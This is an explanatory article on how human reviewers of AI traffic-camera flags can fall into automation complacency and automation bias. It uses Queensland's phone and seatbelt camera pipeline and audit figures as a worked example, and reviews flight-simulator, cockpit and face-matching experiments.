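# Automation complacency in AI-assisted road enforcement: how human review of camera flags fails, and what it costs drivers

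## From photograph to fine: what the software does and what people check

Automated road enforcement uses cameras and software to detect traffic offences without a police officer at the roadside. Speed cameras and red-light cameras measure fairly simple things, such as a car's speed. Newer cameras, in use since about 2020, rely on image-recognition software that sorts photographs by what they appear to show, such as a phone in the driver's hand or no belt across a passenger's chest. Similar software enforces bus lanes and matches number plates against lists of wanted vehicles. The software makes mistakes, so agencies generally have a person check its output before they fine or stop anyone. Drivers therefore rely largely on these reviewers to catch errors, and the reviewers spend their working day looking at cases the software has already selected.

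In March 2020, the Australian state of New South Wales became the first jurisdiction in the world to issue fines from phone-detection cameras, according to CarAdvice's *Queensland mobile phone and seatbelt detection cameras start today*. Neighbouring Queensland followed in 2021, first with warning letters and then, from 1 November, with fines.

The software flags images that may show an offence. A flag is not yet a fine, though public accounts often confuse the two. In March 2026, a regional authority in England put camera trailers in Birmingham and Wolverhampton for a trial. *Two weeks, 19,000 road offences* (Musa, 2026) reports that the software flagged 17,225 potential seatbelt offences and 1,920 potential phone offences over two weeks. The article's headline omits the word "potential", and the West Midlands Combined Authority's *“Belt up and switch off” Mayor issues urgent warning* calls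 the same detections "driving violations". Flags can far outnumber fines. In Queensland in 2024, the software flagged roughly 24 cases for every fine that followed.

Queensland makes a convenient worked example because two privacy assessments and a state audit together describe its program from the roadside to the courtroom.

### The path of one image

Each time a vehicle passes under one of these cameras in Queensland, radar triggers the shutter and the camera takes several high-definition photographs through the windscreen from above. The photographs show the number plate and the front seats, and the camera also records the time, place, speed and direction of travel. Fixed cameras run around the clock, while portable ones move between sites that the state's transport department chooses from crash data. These details come from the *Privacy Impact Assessment Report and Independent Review*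 (2022), which the consultancy IIS Partners wrote for the Queensland Department of Transport and Main Roads.

The software runs inside each camera, so most photographs never leave the roadside. It applies rules that follow the state's traffic regulations, under which a driver may not have a phone in the hand or resting on any part of the body, including the lap, even if the phone is switched off. The photograph therefore has to show what an object is and where it rests, but not what the driver was doing with it. If the software finds no possible offence, the system deletes the images, generally within a short period. If it finds one, it crops out a close-up in which the vehicle cannot be identified and sends it, encrypted, to a database belonging to Acusensus, the company that supplies the cameras. Acusensus signed a A$27.4 million contract extension with the department in December 2024,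 according to iTnews' *Qld AI traffic cameras flagged over missing ethical checks*.

The first person to see the image is a reviewer at the contractor. "Reviewer" here means anyone who decides whether a flag goes further. Throughout the shift, the reviewer downloads cropped images and checks whether each is clear enough and seems to show an offence. The program calls this step "pre-adjudication". The contractor deletes the images its reviewers reject and passes the others to the state. Drivers are unlikely to know about this stage. The Queensland Government's public information page *Mobile phone and seatbelt cameras* describes flagged images as going to the Queensland Revenue Office for review by an authorised officer, and does not mention the contractor's reviewers.

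At the Revenue Office, a branch of the state treasury, an officer opens the case in a web portal that fills in registration details from the state's vehicle database. The officer decides whether the image shows an offence, and a second officer then checks that decision. The Queensland Department of Transport and Main Roads' *Privacy Impact Assessment* (2024), a follow-up by the same consultancy, describes both rounds. Officers have information that the contractor's reviewers lack, including the vehicle's registered operator and any recorded seatbelt exemption. Queensland's legislation requires a human officer to adjudicate before a notice goes out, and the officer who serves it must reasonably believe that the person committed the offence.

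A mailing house then prints the notice with the photographs and posts it to the registered operator, who may not have been driving. The recipient can pay, name another driver in a statutory declaration (a formal signed statement), ask for a review, or contest the fine in court. From this point, a mistake stands unless someone outside the system notices it and acts.

### Wrong flags, wrong fines and missed offences

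A wrong flag is one on a driver who committed no offence, for instance because the software mistook a wallet for a phone or missed a black seatbelt against a black shirt. It costs the driver money only if no reviewer rejects it, which results in a wrong fine. In Athens in 2026, for example, the software mistook a driver scratching an ear for one on the phone, and the driver was fined €350. Police cancelled the fine after checking the footage, according to the Polish motoring site Interia Motoryzacja's *Kamery z AI kontrolują ruch drogowy. Mandat za... drapanie po uchu*.

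A withdrawal is the cancellation of a fine after it has been issued. The Athens withdrawal corrected a factual error, but agencies also withdraw fines out of leniency or because of a legal defect, and some drivers pay wrong fines without complaint. The number of withdrawals is therefore a poor measure of how many fines were wrong.

The opposite mistake is a missed offence, a real offence that the software or a reviewer lets pass. For example, a driver holds a phone low against the door, the software does not flag the photograph, and the camera deletes it. Reviewers cannot correct the software's miss because they see only flagged cases. Careful review can therefore make fines more accurate, but it cannot reduce the number of offences the software misses.

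Reviewers can also miss offences by rejecting correct flags. In Queensland, it is hard to find out how often this happens at the contractor, because the contractor deletes rejected images too. The Revenue Office was still keeping every image it received when the consultants wrote their 2024 assessment, including those in which its officers found no offence. The consultants objected on privacy grounds and recommended deleting images unless there was a specific business reason to keep them. Their concern is reasonable, since the photographs show people inside their cars, but prompt deletion prevents anyone from checking later whether the reviewers were right.

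### The figures for 2024

The Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence*, a September 2025 report to the state parliament, gives figures for each stage. They cover nine portable cameras and twelve fixed lanes over the calendar year 2024. The percentages below are calculated from the auditor's counts.

| Stage | Cases handled | Share that went on to the next stage |
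|---|---|---|
| Software in the camera | 208.4 million assessments | about 1.3% |
| Reviewers at the contractor | 2.7 million assessments | about 5% |
| Officers at the Revenue Office | 137,000 potential offences | about 83% |
| Fines issued | 114,000 fines | – |

The software can assess the same photograph of a car twice, once for a phone and once for a seatbelt. If it did so for every car, the 208.4 million assessments would correspond to about 104 million passing cars. The 114,000 fines include some that the state later withdrew. The auditor's figures do not separate these, so the number of fines that stood is lower by an unknown amount. The percentages are approximate because the auditor rounded the counts and because an image taken in late December may lead to a fine in January.

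Even so, the figures show much about how the work is divided. The software alone decided about 205.7 million assessments, with no human review. Any offences it missed are among them, but the published counts can't be used to estimate how many. The contractor's staff then made most of the human decisions, averaging around 7,400 a day, compared with about 375 cases a day at the Revenue Office. So people reject the great majority of flags at the contractor stage, which the government's public page leaves out.

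The two groups of reviewers also see very different mixes of cases. The answer is no in about nineteen out of twenty cases at the contractor, and yes in about five out of six at the Revenue Office.

The 5% may understate how often the software is right, because reviewers can reject an image as too poor to prove anything even when the driver was holding a phone. The volume of flags is also partly a choice. The Queensland Audit Office explains that the high number of reviews at the contractor allows people to check more of the software's assessments while its accuracy improves. Software that flags more images will miss fewer offences but produce more wrong flags, which the program relies on people to catch.

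The 83% is no easier to interpret. Officers did not approve everything they received, since about 23,000 cases reached them and did not become fines. Some of those were presumably wrong flags that the contractor's reviewers had let through. Others may have involved an exemption on the vehicle database or another obstacle unrelated to the photograph. More importantly, the pass rate doesn't show how many of the approved cases were wrong flags.

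At such volumes, reviewers with error rates that sound low could still approve many wrong fines. Suppose that about 2.6 million of the flags at the contractor showed no offence, and that the reviewers there wrongly approved 1% of them. The Revenue Office would then receive 26,000 wrong flags, slightly more than the total number of cases that went no further there. If its officers approved 5% of those, 1,300 drivers would receive wrong fines in a year, or about one in ninety of all fines. Both error rates are invented, and the real ones could be much better or worse.

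### What Queensland does to guard against error, and what the auditor found missing

The program has safeguards beyond the sequence of reviews. The Queensland Audit Office lists weekly audits by the transport department, quarterly meetings with the contractor about its performance targets, and automatic cropping that hides irrelevant details from the contractor's reviewers. Two people at the Revenue Office review every potential offence. Staff there also comment on the software's performance, and the department passes their comments to the contractor. Anyone who receives a notice can contest it in court.

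According to the 2024 assessment for the Queensland Department of Transport and Main Roads, new reviewers at the Revenue Office also attend a several-day, face-to-face induction, with separate sessions on phones, seatbelts, exemptions and quality assurance, and practise alongside colleagues.

Several of these safeguards take human judgement as the standard of correctness. The weekly audits test whether the software's results are consistent with human assessments. They will expose a flag that reviewers rejected, but if the software and the reviewer both mistake a wallet for a phone, the audit will record agreement. The second officer at the Revenue Office can catch the first officer's mistakes only to the extent that the two make different ones. According to the 2022 assessment for the Queensland Department of Transport and Main Roads, the contractor also improves the software using the yes-or-no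 answers that reviewers give on cropped images. Careful answers improve the next version, but if reviewers tended to approve doubtful flags, their approvals would train the software to treat such flags as correct.

The reviewers' accuracy is therefore the most important thing to know, but there is little evidence about it. In 2022 the consultants noted that the accuracy of decisions had not been a primary focus of the program, and they recommended analyzing the accuracy of quality-assurance decisions over the long run and publishing the results. In their follow-up for the Queensland Department of Transport and Main Roads two years later, they marked this recommendation "Not fully addressed" because quality assurance was in place but nobody had done the analysis.

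The consultants had pointed to New South Wales as a model. Reported errors there fell from 4% when enforcement began to less than 1% later. The drop is encouraging, but the figure covers only errors that came to light, for example through a statutory declaration or a successful challenge. It excludes drivers who paid a wrong fine without challenging it.

The Queensland Audit Office criticised how the state's transport department managed the cameras' risks. Since September 2024, Queensland's policy on artificial intelligence has required departments to assess the ethical risks of AI systems within a recognised framework. The transport department had assessed privacy and some related matters before the policy existed, but it had not done a full ethical risk assessment of the cameras. The auditor therefore concluded that the department did not know whether it had identified and managed all the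 risks. One risk the auditor listed was an inadequate "human in the loop", the usual phrase for a person who takes part in an automated decision. The auditor credited the department with introducing human review and other controls, but said it still needed to assess whether they were complete and effective. The department promised to finish an assessment by 31 December 2025.

The audit examined how the department managed the system's risks. Its purpose was not to recheck photographs and count how many of the 114,000 fines were wrong, so its findings don't show whether Queensland's reviewers perform well or badly.

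### Two ways of relying too much on a machine

A trained person checking a photograph may not always notice when the software is wrong. The reasons to think so come mostly from research on people who work with other kinds of automation, as does the vocabulary used here. The Queensland documents do not measure either of the tendencies described here, so the road examples that follow are illustrations, except where they describe Queensland's own procedure.

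Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than its known failures warrant, so that its errors go unnoticed. For example, an officer might know that the software sometimes flags a wallet as a phone. After several hundred correct flags in a row, the officer might only glance at each new image before approving it, and miss a wallet that would be obvious after a few more seconds of looking.

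Automation bias means giving a machine's output more weight than the evidence supports. For example, an officer may study an image carefully and see a dark rectangular shape near the driver's knee that could be a phone or part of the seat. Without the flag, the officer would call the image inconclusive, but the flag tips the decision towards a fine. In practice, automation bias can be hard to tell apart from complacency, in which the officer does not examine the evidence properly, because both may end in the same approval.

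Either tendency can produce an error of commission, which is acting on a machine's wrong advice. In road enforcement, that means approving a wrong flag, and the driver receives a wrong fine unless a later reviewer steps in. An error of omission is failing to act because the machine raised no alarm. For example, a police officer who relies on a number-plate reader misses a passing stolen car because the device gives no alert and the officer does not look up.

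Someone who reviews only flagged photographs can still make errors of omission, because a photograph can contain more than the software flagged. The 2022 assessment for the Queensland Department of Transport and Main Roads found that when the software had flagged only the driver, the state's adjudicators did not consider the front-seat passenger, who was visible in the same image. This practice makes sense for privacy and saves time, but if the software overlooked a passenger without a seatbelt, the offence would go unrecorded even though an adjudicator had the picture open.

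## Why people stop checking a machine that is usually right

The usual explanation of automation complacency is that a person overseeing a machine that performs well comes to trust it, turns their attention to other things, and doesn't notice when it eventually fails. Psychologists developed this explanation for pilots and industrial plant operators, and tested it mostly in flight simulators. None of the experiments described here used traffic reviewers, so how far the explanation applies to them depends on how similar their work is to the work studied.

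### Watching for something that rarely happens

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that engineers automate a task because a machine does it better than a person, and then ask a person to make sure the machine is doing it properly. She argued that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little is happening. People also come to feel distant from a process they no longer control, a point that Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2017), in *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, trace to the same paper.

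The half-hour limit came from older research on vigilance, the ability to keep watching for rare and unpredictable events. Buckley and colleagues (2016) credit Norman Mackworth's 1948 work with identifying the "vigilance decrement", the decline in people's ability to detect such events as a watch goes on. In a typical laboratory test, a person watches a long series of similar events and responds only to the few that differ. According to Grier and colleagues (2003), those few usually make up 2% to 5% of the total, and the share can be even lower in real jobs such as airport baggage inspection.

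Psychologists disagree about why performance declines. Some think watching is hard work that drains a limited supply of attention, while others think it is so monotonous that the mind drifts. Grier and colleagues take the first view, against a long tradition of treating such work as tedious but undemanding. Evidence from a driving simulator also fits this view. People who spent 40 minutes watching a partly automated car for hazards detected fewer as time passed, did worse when the watching was more demanding, and reported high workload and stress.

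Young and Stanton, in *Attention and automation*, explain poor performance in easy jobs differently. They propose that a person's capacity for attention shrinks to fit the work, so someone with too little to do has less attention available when something goes wrong. The disagreement affects how reviewers should be managed. If the work exhausts them, they need rest and a slower pace, but if it is too easy, a slower pace could reduce their attention further.

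Neither view implies that a conscientious enough person could watch without lapses. In *The Sustained Attention Paradox*, a commentary based on earlier research rather than new data, Sharpe and Tyndall argue that perfect vigilance is "fundamentally impossible". The claim is plausible, but an agency can't use it to estimate how many lapses to expect.

### The flight-simulator experiments

Vigilance research explains why people miss rare events in general, but it does not show that a reliable machine makes them miss more of them. An earlier simulation of air traffic control tested the prediction that people with a computer aid would be worse at catching the situations the aid missed, and the results did not support it.

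In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh presented what they called the first empirical evidence of automation complacency. In two experiments, 40 people worked through a flight simulation on a personal computer over four 30-minute sessions. The details that follow come from a technical report for the US Navy, *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), which describes what was apparently the first of the two experiments, with 24 participants aged 19 to 43.

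Participants had three tasks on one screen. They did two by hand throughout, using a joystick to keep a moving target in the centre of a window and switching pumps on and off to hold two fuel tanks at a set level. The third was to monitor four temperature and pressure meters with a computer's help. Sixteen times in every ten minutes, a pointer drifted from the middle of its scale. Usually the computer detected the fault, turned on a red warning light and corrected the fault within four seconds. When the computer missed a fault, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had to notice the pointer and press a key. If the participant did nothing, the pointer went back to normal ten seconds after the fault began.

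The experimenters told participants that the computer was not completely reliable and that they had to catch whatever it missed. They also told participants to focus on the joystick and the fuel.

The experimenters varied the computer's reliability. For some participants it stayed the same, either high (the computer caught 14 faults out of 16, or 87.5%) or low (9 out of 16, or about 56%). For the others it switched between those two levels every ten minutes. Average reliability was therefore about 72% in both groups, which differed only in whether reliability changed during the experiment.

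The two groups did not differ significantly in the first ten minutes. In every later ten-minute block, the people with the steady computer caught significantly fewer of its failures. After the fourth block, the group with the variable computer was catching more than 80%, while the steady group's detection rate stayed low. For the last 20 minutes, the experimenters turned off the automatic monitoring to imitate a complete breakdown. The steady group improved but still did worse than the variable group.

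Parasuraman and colleagues checked several other explanations. The two groups had been equally good at monitoring the meters by hand. The variable group did not neglect the joystick or the fuel to watch the meters, and it did not trade speed for accuracy. The team preferred the explanation that people form an idea of a device when they first encounter it, and that this idea becomes fixed if the device keeps behaving the same way. Changes in the device's behaviour would keep the idea from becoming fixed.

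High reliability probably makes people check less, but an unreliable machine does not guarantee careful checking. In the experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, participants in the steady group whose computer missed seven faults every ten minutes, almost half the total, were about as complacent as those whose computer missed only two, an eighth of the total. The researchers found this somewhat surprising, and with so few participants in each arrangement, the experiment could have missed a real difference. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019) review later research in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* and conclude that complacency is more likely with highly reliable systems. They also describe an experiment in which people caught more failures when the machine was less reliable, though still fewer than when they did the whole task by hand.

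In the second 1993 experiment, which matters more for traffic reviewers, Parasuraman and colleagues removed the joystick and fuel tasks, so monitoring was the only task left. Participants then detected failures very efficiently, whether the computer's reliability was steady or variable. Complacency in these experiments therefore depended on having other tasks to do.

Even the better computer in these experiments missed two faults every ten minutes, far more often than most real equipment fails. *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (Molloy and Parasuraman, 1996) examined automation that failed only once in a session. People handling several tasks at once often missed the failure, and did so more often late in the session than early. An agency therefore can't assume that reviewers will notice an error because it is rare.

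### Where the attention goes

The effect disappeared in the second experiment, which suggests that complacency has more to do with how people divide their attention than with laziness or blind faith. A pilot who stops steering sees the consequences almost at once, but one who stops watching an automated gauge usually sees none, because the automation is usually working. The longer nothing goes wrong, the safer it seems to look away. Gouraud and colleagues give the example of an Eastern Airlines L-1011 that crashed in clear weather while its crew concentrated on a light in the cockpit. Nobody noticed that the autopilot had disengaged and the aircraft was slowly descending.

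In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed research on complacency and automation bias. They concluded that the two are overlapping results of working with automation, and that attention plays a central part in both.

Studies of eye movements support the account of complacency. According to Merritt and colleagues, people who missed a machine's errors spent less time looking at the part of the screen that showed what the machine was doing. Moving the automated task to the middle of the screen did not solve the problem in two studies, presumably because participants could see the display without thinking about it. Rearranging a reviewer's screen may therefore not fix complacency.

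Parasuraman and Manzey also reported that experts become complacent as well as beginners, and that simple practice does not cure it. They concluded that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias. These findings come from other fields, but they are a reason for caution about two common assurances in road enforcement: that the reviewers are experienced and that they have been told to check carefully. The participants in the 1992 experiment also knew that their computer made mistakes and had clear instructions to catch them. "Simple practice" means more of the same work, so the finding about practice does not rule out training that deliberately confronts people with the machine's failures.

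Complacency may not require a conscious feeling of trust. Farrell and Lewandowsky, in *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation*, built a computer model of a human operator from a network of simple connected units. The model reproduced the main experimental results, including the basic complacency effect and the advantage of variable reliability. This shows that fairly basic processes could produce the pattern without the operator deciding to stop checking, though it does not prove that people work the same way.

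### How little checking is too little?

The word "complacency" implies a fault, and not everyone accepts that the experiments demonstrated one. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki made the best-known objection in *Attention and complacency* (2000). Someone with several things to watch will sometimes be looking elsewhere when a failure occurs, even if they divide their attention as well as possible. A missed failure is therefore not proof of complacency. To show complacency, a researcher has to work out how often the person should have checked and show that they checked less often.

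A simple calculation illustrates what such a standard would involve for a traffic reviewer. Suppose an officer has glanced at a flagged photograph and is inclined to approve it. A longer look is worthwhile if

p × q × H > c

where p is the probability that the flag is wrong, q is the probability that a longer look would reveal the mistake, H is the harm done by a wrong fine, and c is the cost of the extra time. Take some invented figures: one such flag in a hundred is wrong, a longer look would expose half of the mistakes, and a wrong fine does A$1,000 of harm. The longer look then prevents A$5 of harm on average. Ten seconds of an officer's time, at A$60 an hour, costs about 17 cents. An officer who only glances is clearly checking too little.

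The answer changes if the agency counts only its own costs. Suppose that one wrongly fined driver in ten complains, and that each complaint costs the agency A$50 to handle. The longer look now saves the agency an average of 2.5 cents but costs it 17 cents. The quick glance is then efficient for the agency, although it is still complacent if drivers' losses are counted. So the "optimal" rate of checking depends partly on the choice of whose losses to count, which no experiment can settle.

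In *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* (2004), Bagheri and Jamieson tried to supply the missing standard for the flight simulation by calculating the best way to divide attention among the tasks and penalizing departures from it. In their model, the best division is the same however reliable the automation is. They applied the model to data from an earlier experiment and found that participants with steady, highly reliable automation had monitored less efficiently than the others.

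But those participants became more efficient over time. If growing trust had been making them complacent, their monitoring should have become worse. Bagheri and Jamieson concluded that complacency did not explain the poor results. Their analysis does not entirely rule out complacency, since the people with the reliable machine still fell short of the best strategy, but it casts doubt on the idea that people gradually check less as their trust grows.

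Later researchers have largely accepted that they need a standard. According to Merritt and colleagues, definitions now generally share three elements: a person monitors an automated system, does so less often than some standard requires, and performance suffers as a result. Researchers still disagree about the last element. Some infer complacency only when an error has occurred, which Merritt and colleagues consider somewhat circular because it defines the behaviour partly by its expected result. For example, an officer who only glances at each photograph is checking just as poorly on a day when all the flags are correct.

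Merritt and colleagues also note that it may be rational to favour manual tasks when a machine is highly reliable. They thus concede much of Moray and Inagaki's point that shifting attention away from a reliable machine is not necessarily a mistake, even though some failures will then go unnoticed.

Complacency can also be measured by asking people about their attitudes. An older questionnaire measured mainly whether respondents trusted various machines, such as cash machines and aircraft landing systems. Merritt and colleagues wrote ten new statements about using and monitoring automation under a heavy workload, and tested them on 475 people recruited online. The answers fell into two groups, one about using automation to reduce workload and one about monitoring it. Only the monitoring answers were related to how often respondents said they would check a machine in imaginary situations,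 and the correlation was moderate (0.42 in magnitude). Both measures were self-reported and nobody watched the respondents work, so the questionnaire isn't a sound basis for choosing or rejecting traffic reviewers.

Officers at Queensland's Revenue Office may be approving sound cases after checking them properly, so a high approval rate there is not evidence of complacency. To tell whether they are complacent, an investigator would need to know how long officers looked at each image and how often a longer look would have changed the decision, and the published figures include neither.

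### What carries over to traffic reviewers

A reviewer's job differs from the simulated cockpit task in ways that should make complacency less likely. Participants in the simulation could miss a failing meter because they were looking at something else and the fault soon vanished. A reviewer has to open every flagged image and give an answer, and the photograph stays on the screen until then. A reviewer who checks too little still looks at the image, but too briefly or superficially.

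Many reviewers have only one task, and Parasuraman and colleagues found no complacency under that condition. This is the strongest reason to doubt that their main result applies to road review, but it isn't conclusive. Their participants were looking for a pointer that had moved off centre, which is easy to recognise for anyone paying attention. Telling a wallet from a phone in a photograph taken through a windscreen is much harder. The experiment also lasted a couple of hours in total, while reviewers do this work for whole shifts. Even a reviewer with a single task has to divide their time between the image on the screen and those still in the queue.

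A French experiment comes closer to the reviewer's situation. Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2018), in *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble*, asked 16 volunteers at an aerospace research organisation to supervise a simulated drone while an autopilot steered it around obstacles. Their only job was to click one button to acknowledge each manoeuvre and another if the autopilot was about to cause a collision. Each volunteer did this for about 50 minutes on two separate days. The autopilot chose the wrong side in 27 of 67 encounters on one day and in only five on the other. About every two minutes, a second screen displayed a question about what they had just been thinking.

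The volunteers reported thinking about something unrelated to the task in 30% of their answers during the first ten minutes and 47% during the last ten. They trusted the unreliable autopilot less and found it more demanding to supervise, but their minds wandered to unrelated matters about as often with either version. When their minds had wandered, they rated the work as less demanding and their pupils were narrower, which Gouraud and colleagues interpret as signs that they were less engaged.

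The volunteers' minds wandered even though they had to click to acknowledge every decision. Reviewers also click through one machine decision after another. The volunteers' attention drifted with time whether or not they trusted the machine, whereas the usual explanation links the drift to trust. A sample of 16 is too small to rule out a modest effect of reliability, though, and people whose minds wander do not always miss errors. The experiment supports the concern that reviewers' attention will fade during a long session, but it gives no estimate of how many wrong flags they would approve as a result.

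The idea that people come to trust a reliable machine fits some reviewers better than others. At Queensland's contractor, reviewers forward only about one flag in twenty. They have little reason to trust software that is wrong so often, and if they approved flags without looking, the mistakes would soon be obvious. Their work is more like a classic vigilance task, with real offences as the rare events. If their attention fades, they may well miss offences, although rarity also affects how readily people decide that a flag shows one.

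At the Revenue Office, by contrast, about five cases in six lead to a fine. As far as the officers can tell, approval is normally the right answer, and they could easily start approving cases out of habit. The rate is close to the 87.5% reliability of the better computer in the 1992 experiment, though the comparison is rough because some of the Queensland cases failed for reasons unrelated to the photograph. It still suggests that an officer can regularly encounter bad cases and be at risk of complacency. Participants in the simulation encountered failures every few minutes, and those with the steady computer kept missing them.

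Both settings also lack feedback. When participants in the simulation missed a fault, the pointer returned to its place after ten seconds and they got no sign of their mistake. Likewise, when an officer approves a wrong flag, the case leaves the screen as usual. The driver may not complain for weeks, or may simply pay. Unless the agency tells the officer about the mistake, a quick glance will seem to have worked as well as a careful look.

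The original theory applies most directly to a different part of road enforcement, the number-plate reader in a patrol car. The officer has to drive, listen to the radio and watch the traffic while the device scans plates, much as people in the simulated cockpit had several manual tasks competing with an automated one. If the device misses a wanted car, it gives no alert, just as the green light stayed on when the simulated computer failed, so the expected mistake is an error of omission. The experiments are less informative about what happens after an alert, because the officer then has a specific claim to check.

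Reviewers may also be slow to notice when the software changes. In Queensland, the contractor uses reviewers' answers to improve the software, so its pattern of mistakes will change. An update could reduce wrong flags overall but introduce a new kind, for example by misreading a particular style of seatbelt. Experiments in 2026 examined whether and when people notice such "silent" failures, in which a system gets worse without warning. Researchers do not yet know how much worse a machine must get before the person overseeing it reports a problem.

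## How a flag changes what the reviewer sees

Looking carefully does not fully protect a reviewer from the software's mistakes. The reviewer already knows that the software has detected a possible phone or a missing belt, and this can affect how they interpret a dark wallet or a hand at the ear. They could study the image for a full minute and still read it the way the flag suggests. The experiments that demonstrate this kind of automation bias tested students, pilots, doctors and members of the public. The evidence from road enforcement itself is limited to individual cases and a few counts.

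### Evidence, confirmation and deference

A reviewer may treat the flag as evidence, and a flag from software that is often right does carry some information. But every image in the queue has a flag, so it can't help the reviewer tell one case from another. The flag is also based on the same photograph the reviewer sees. Suppose the software flagged a dark rectangle near the driver's knee because dark rectangles there are usually phones. A reviewer who notices the rectangle, and then takes the flag as a second reason to think it's a phone, has counted the rectangle twice. Giving the flag extra weight makes sense only if the software detects something in the image that a person can't see.

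A flag may also change what the reviewer looks for. A reviewer who is looking for a phone may stop at the first phone-like edge, without considering that the driver could be holding a wallet, a drink or nothing. In *How did AI and humans get this mobile phone fine so wrong?*, Mulach describes a Brisbane driver fined A$1,161 for having a phone on his lap. Both photographs on the notice showed the phone in a windscreen mount, which is legal, and the Queensland Revenue Office withdrew the fine after the reporter investigated. The officers may have found the phone they expected and not checked where it was, but a clerical mistake could also explain the fine.

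A reviewer may also doubt a flag but approve it anyway, because agreeing takes less effort or overruling the system seems more likely to attract blame than following it. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) lists similar motives among people who use cockpit computers: they take mental shortcuts, make less effort when they share a task, and defer to a machine as they would to an authority. These motives can combine with the other two processes, and an approval alone does not show which of them led to it.

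### The cockpit experiment

In 1999 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published what Aviation Today called the first direct comparison of cockpit tasks with and without a computer aid. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes what was evidently the same experiment in more detail. Eighty students each flew eight short simulated flights, using a joystick to follow a moving target while they watched a map and gauges. Half of them had an aid that announced events and recommended which button to press. Of 100 events, the aid handled 88 correctly, failed to announce six, and gave a wrong instruction for six. The map and gauges on the screen always showed the correct answer. The experimenters told the students this and warned them that the aid could be wrong.

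| Type of event | Students with the aid | Students without it |
|---|---|---|
| Six events the aid failed to announce | Missed 41% | Missed 3% |
| Six events with a wrong instruction | Followed it 65% of the time | No instruction to follow |
| All 100 events | 88.7 correct on average | 83.7 correct on average |

Only one student never followed a wrong instruction, and nearly a quarter followed all six. But the aid improved performance overall, because students responded correctly to more of the 88 events that it handled well. The experiment shows that people can do better on average with an aid while doing much worse when it fails, and a traffic reviewer's job is to catch those failures.

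The students followed most of the aid's wrong instructions, but high trust doesn't explain why. On average, they estimated that its instructions were right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. Those who agreed that the aid had let them off-load responsibility tended to follow more wrong instructions (a correlation of 0.66). This fits deference, although the students answered the questionnaire after the flights and may have been rationalising what they had done.

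The students were busy with the joystick, so some of them probably obeyed without looking at the gauges. That is closer to complacency than to misjudgement. Research on prescribing software suggests that both complacency and misjudgement happen. According to *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, people who check less make more errors of commission (acting on wrong advice), but some participants have followed wrong advice even after opening information that contradicted it. Researchers call this "looking but not seeing".

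Professional pilots made similar errors. In simulated flights that Aviation Today describes, almost all the pilots shut down an engine in response to a false fire message, though they could have checked five other indicators of fire. Afterwards they said on a questionnaire that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. In a simulator study by Mosier, Skitka and Heers, pilots describing their decisions tended to "remember" cues they would have expected but which had not appeared. If reviewers' memories work the same way, an officer's sincere recollection of seeing a phone is weak evidence that the photograph showed one.

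Later research extended these findings to medicine. In a 2012 systematic review, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt concluded that wrong advice from clinical decision aids makes wrong decisions more likely.

### A lower standard of proof

Face matching is more like a traffic reviewer's work than flying is. Police and border officers decide whether two photographs show the same person, sometimes after seeing the result from face-recognition software. As in road review, the images are often ambiguous and the officer has to decide yes or no.

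Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, gave 376 volunteers in Maryland a booklet of face pairs and asked how certain they were, on a seven-point scale, that each pair showed one person or two. One group saw only the faces. The other groups also saw a label, "same person" or "different people", which they believed came from either a computer or a human. For every pair, half the volunteers who received labels saw "same" and half saw "different", so half the labels were wrong. All volunteers could take as long as they wanted.

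To find out what the labels did, the team used signal detection theory, which separates two things that an ordinary error rate mixes together. Sensitivity, written d′, is how well someone can tell the two kinds of case apart. The decision criterion is how much evidence they demand before saying yes. In traffic review, if H is the share of real offences that a reviewer approves and F is the share of wrong flags that the same reviewer approves, then

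d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. A reviewer who relaxes the criterion raises both H and F while d′ stays the same.

Howard and colleagues found that volunteers could tell matching faces from non-matching ones equally well with and without labels. The labels changed their criterion for calling two faces a match, shifting answers by a full step on the scale, equivalent to going from "not sure" to "somewhat certain". Fysh and Bindemann, who had run an earlier experiment of this kind, thought that labels might draw attention away from the faces, but that should have made volunteers worse at telling matches from non-matches.

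A shift of this sort could do a lot of damage in road enforcement without anyone noticing a drop in skill. An imaginary reviewer with a d′ of 2 and a balanced criterion approves 84% of real offences and 16% of wrong flags. If the flag lowers the criterion by half a standard deviation, the reviewer approves 93% of real offences and 31% of wrong flags. The reviewer's d′ is still 2 and the agency catches more offenders, but almost twice as many innocent drivers still have a flag against them after review.

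The labels swayed volunteers equally whether volunteers believed they came from a computer or a person, even though volunteers trusted people less than computers to identify faces. Awe of technology is therefore unlikely to be the main cause. So an officer at Queensland's Revenue Office may also be swayed by knowing that a contractor's reviewer has already passed an image.

Howard and colleagues conclude that the labels changed how similar the faces looked to people. Their data can't establish this, because people who saw the faces as before but were readier to answer "same" would produce the same results. The distinction makes no difference to the driver, but it matters when designing a remedy, since a stricter rule about when to approve might correct a reviewer's readiness to say yes more easily than their perception. The volunteers were also members of the public judging a dozen pairs,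 most of them chosen to be hard, and their mistakes harmed nobody.

Later experiments have reproduced the effect and identified conditions that strengthen it. *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* (Barragan, Howard and colleagues, 2022) found that people relied more on the algorithm when masks hid part of the face. Glare on a windscreen or a blurred hand may similarly make traffic reviewers rely more on the camera's flag, though nobody appears to have tested this.

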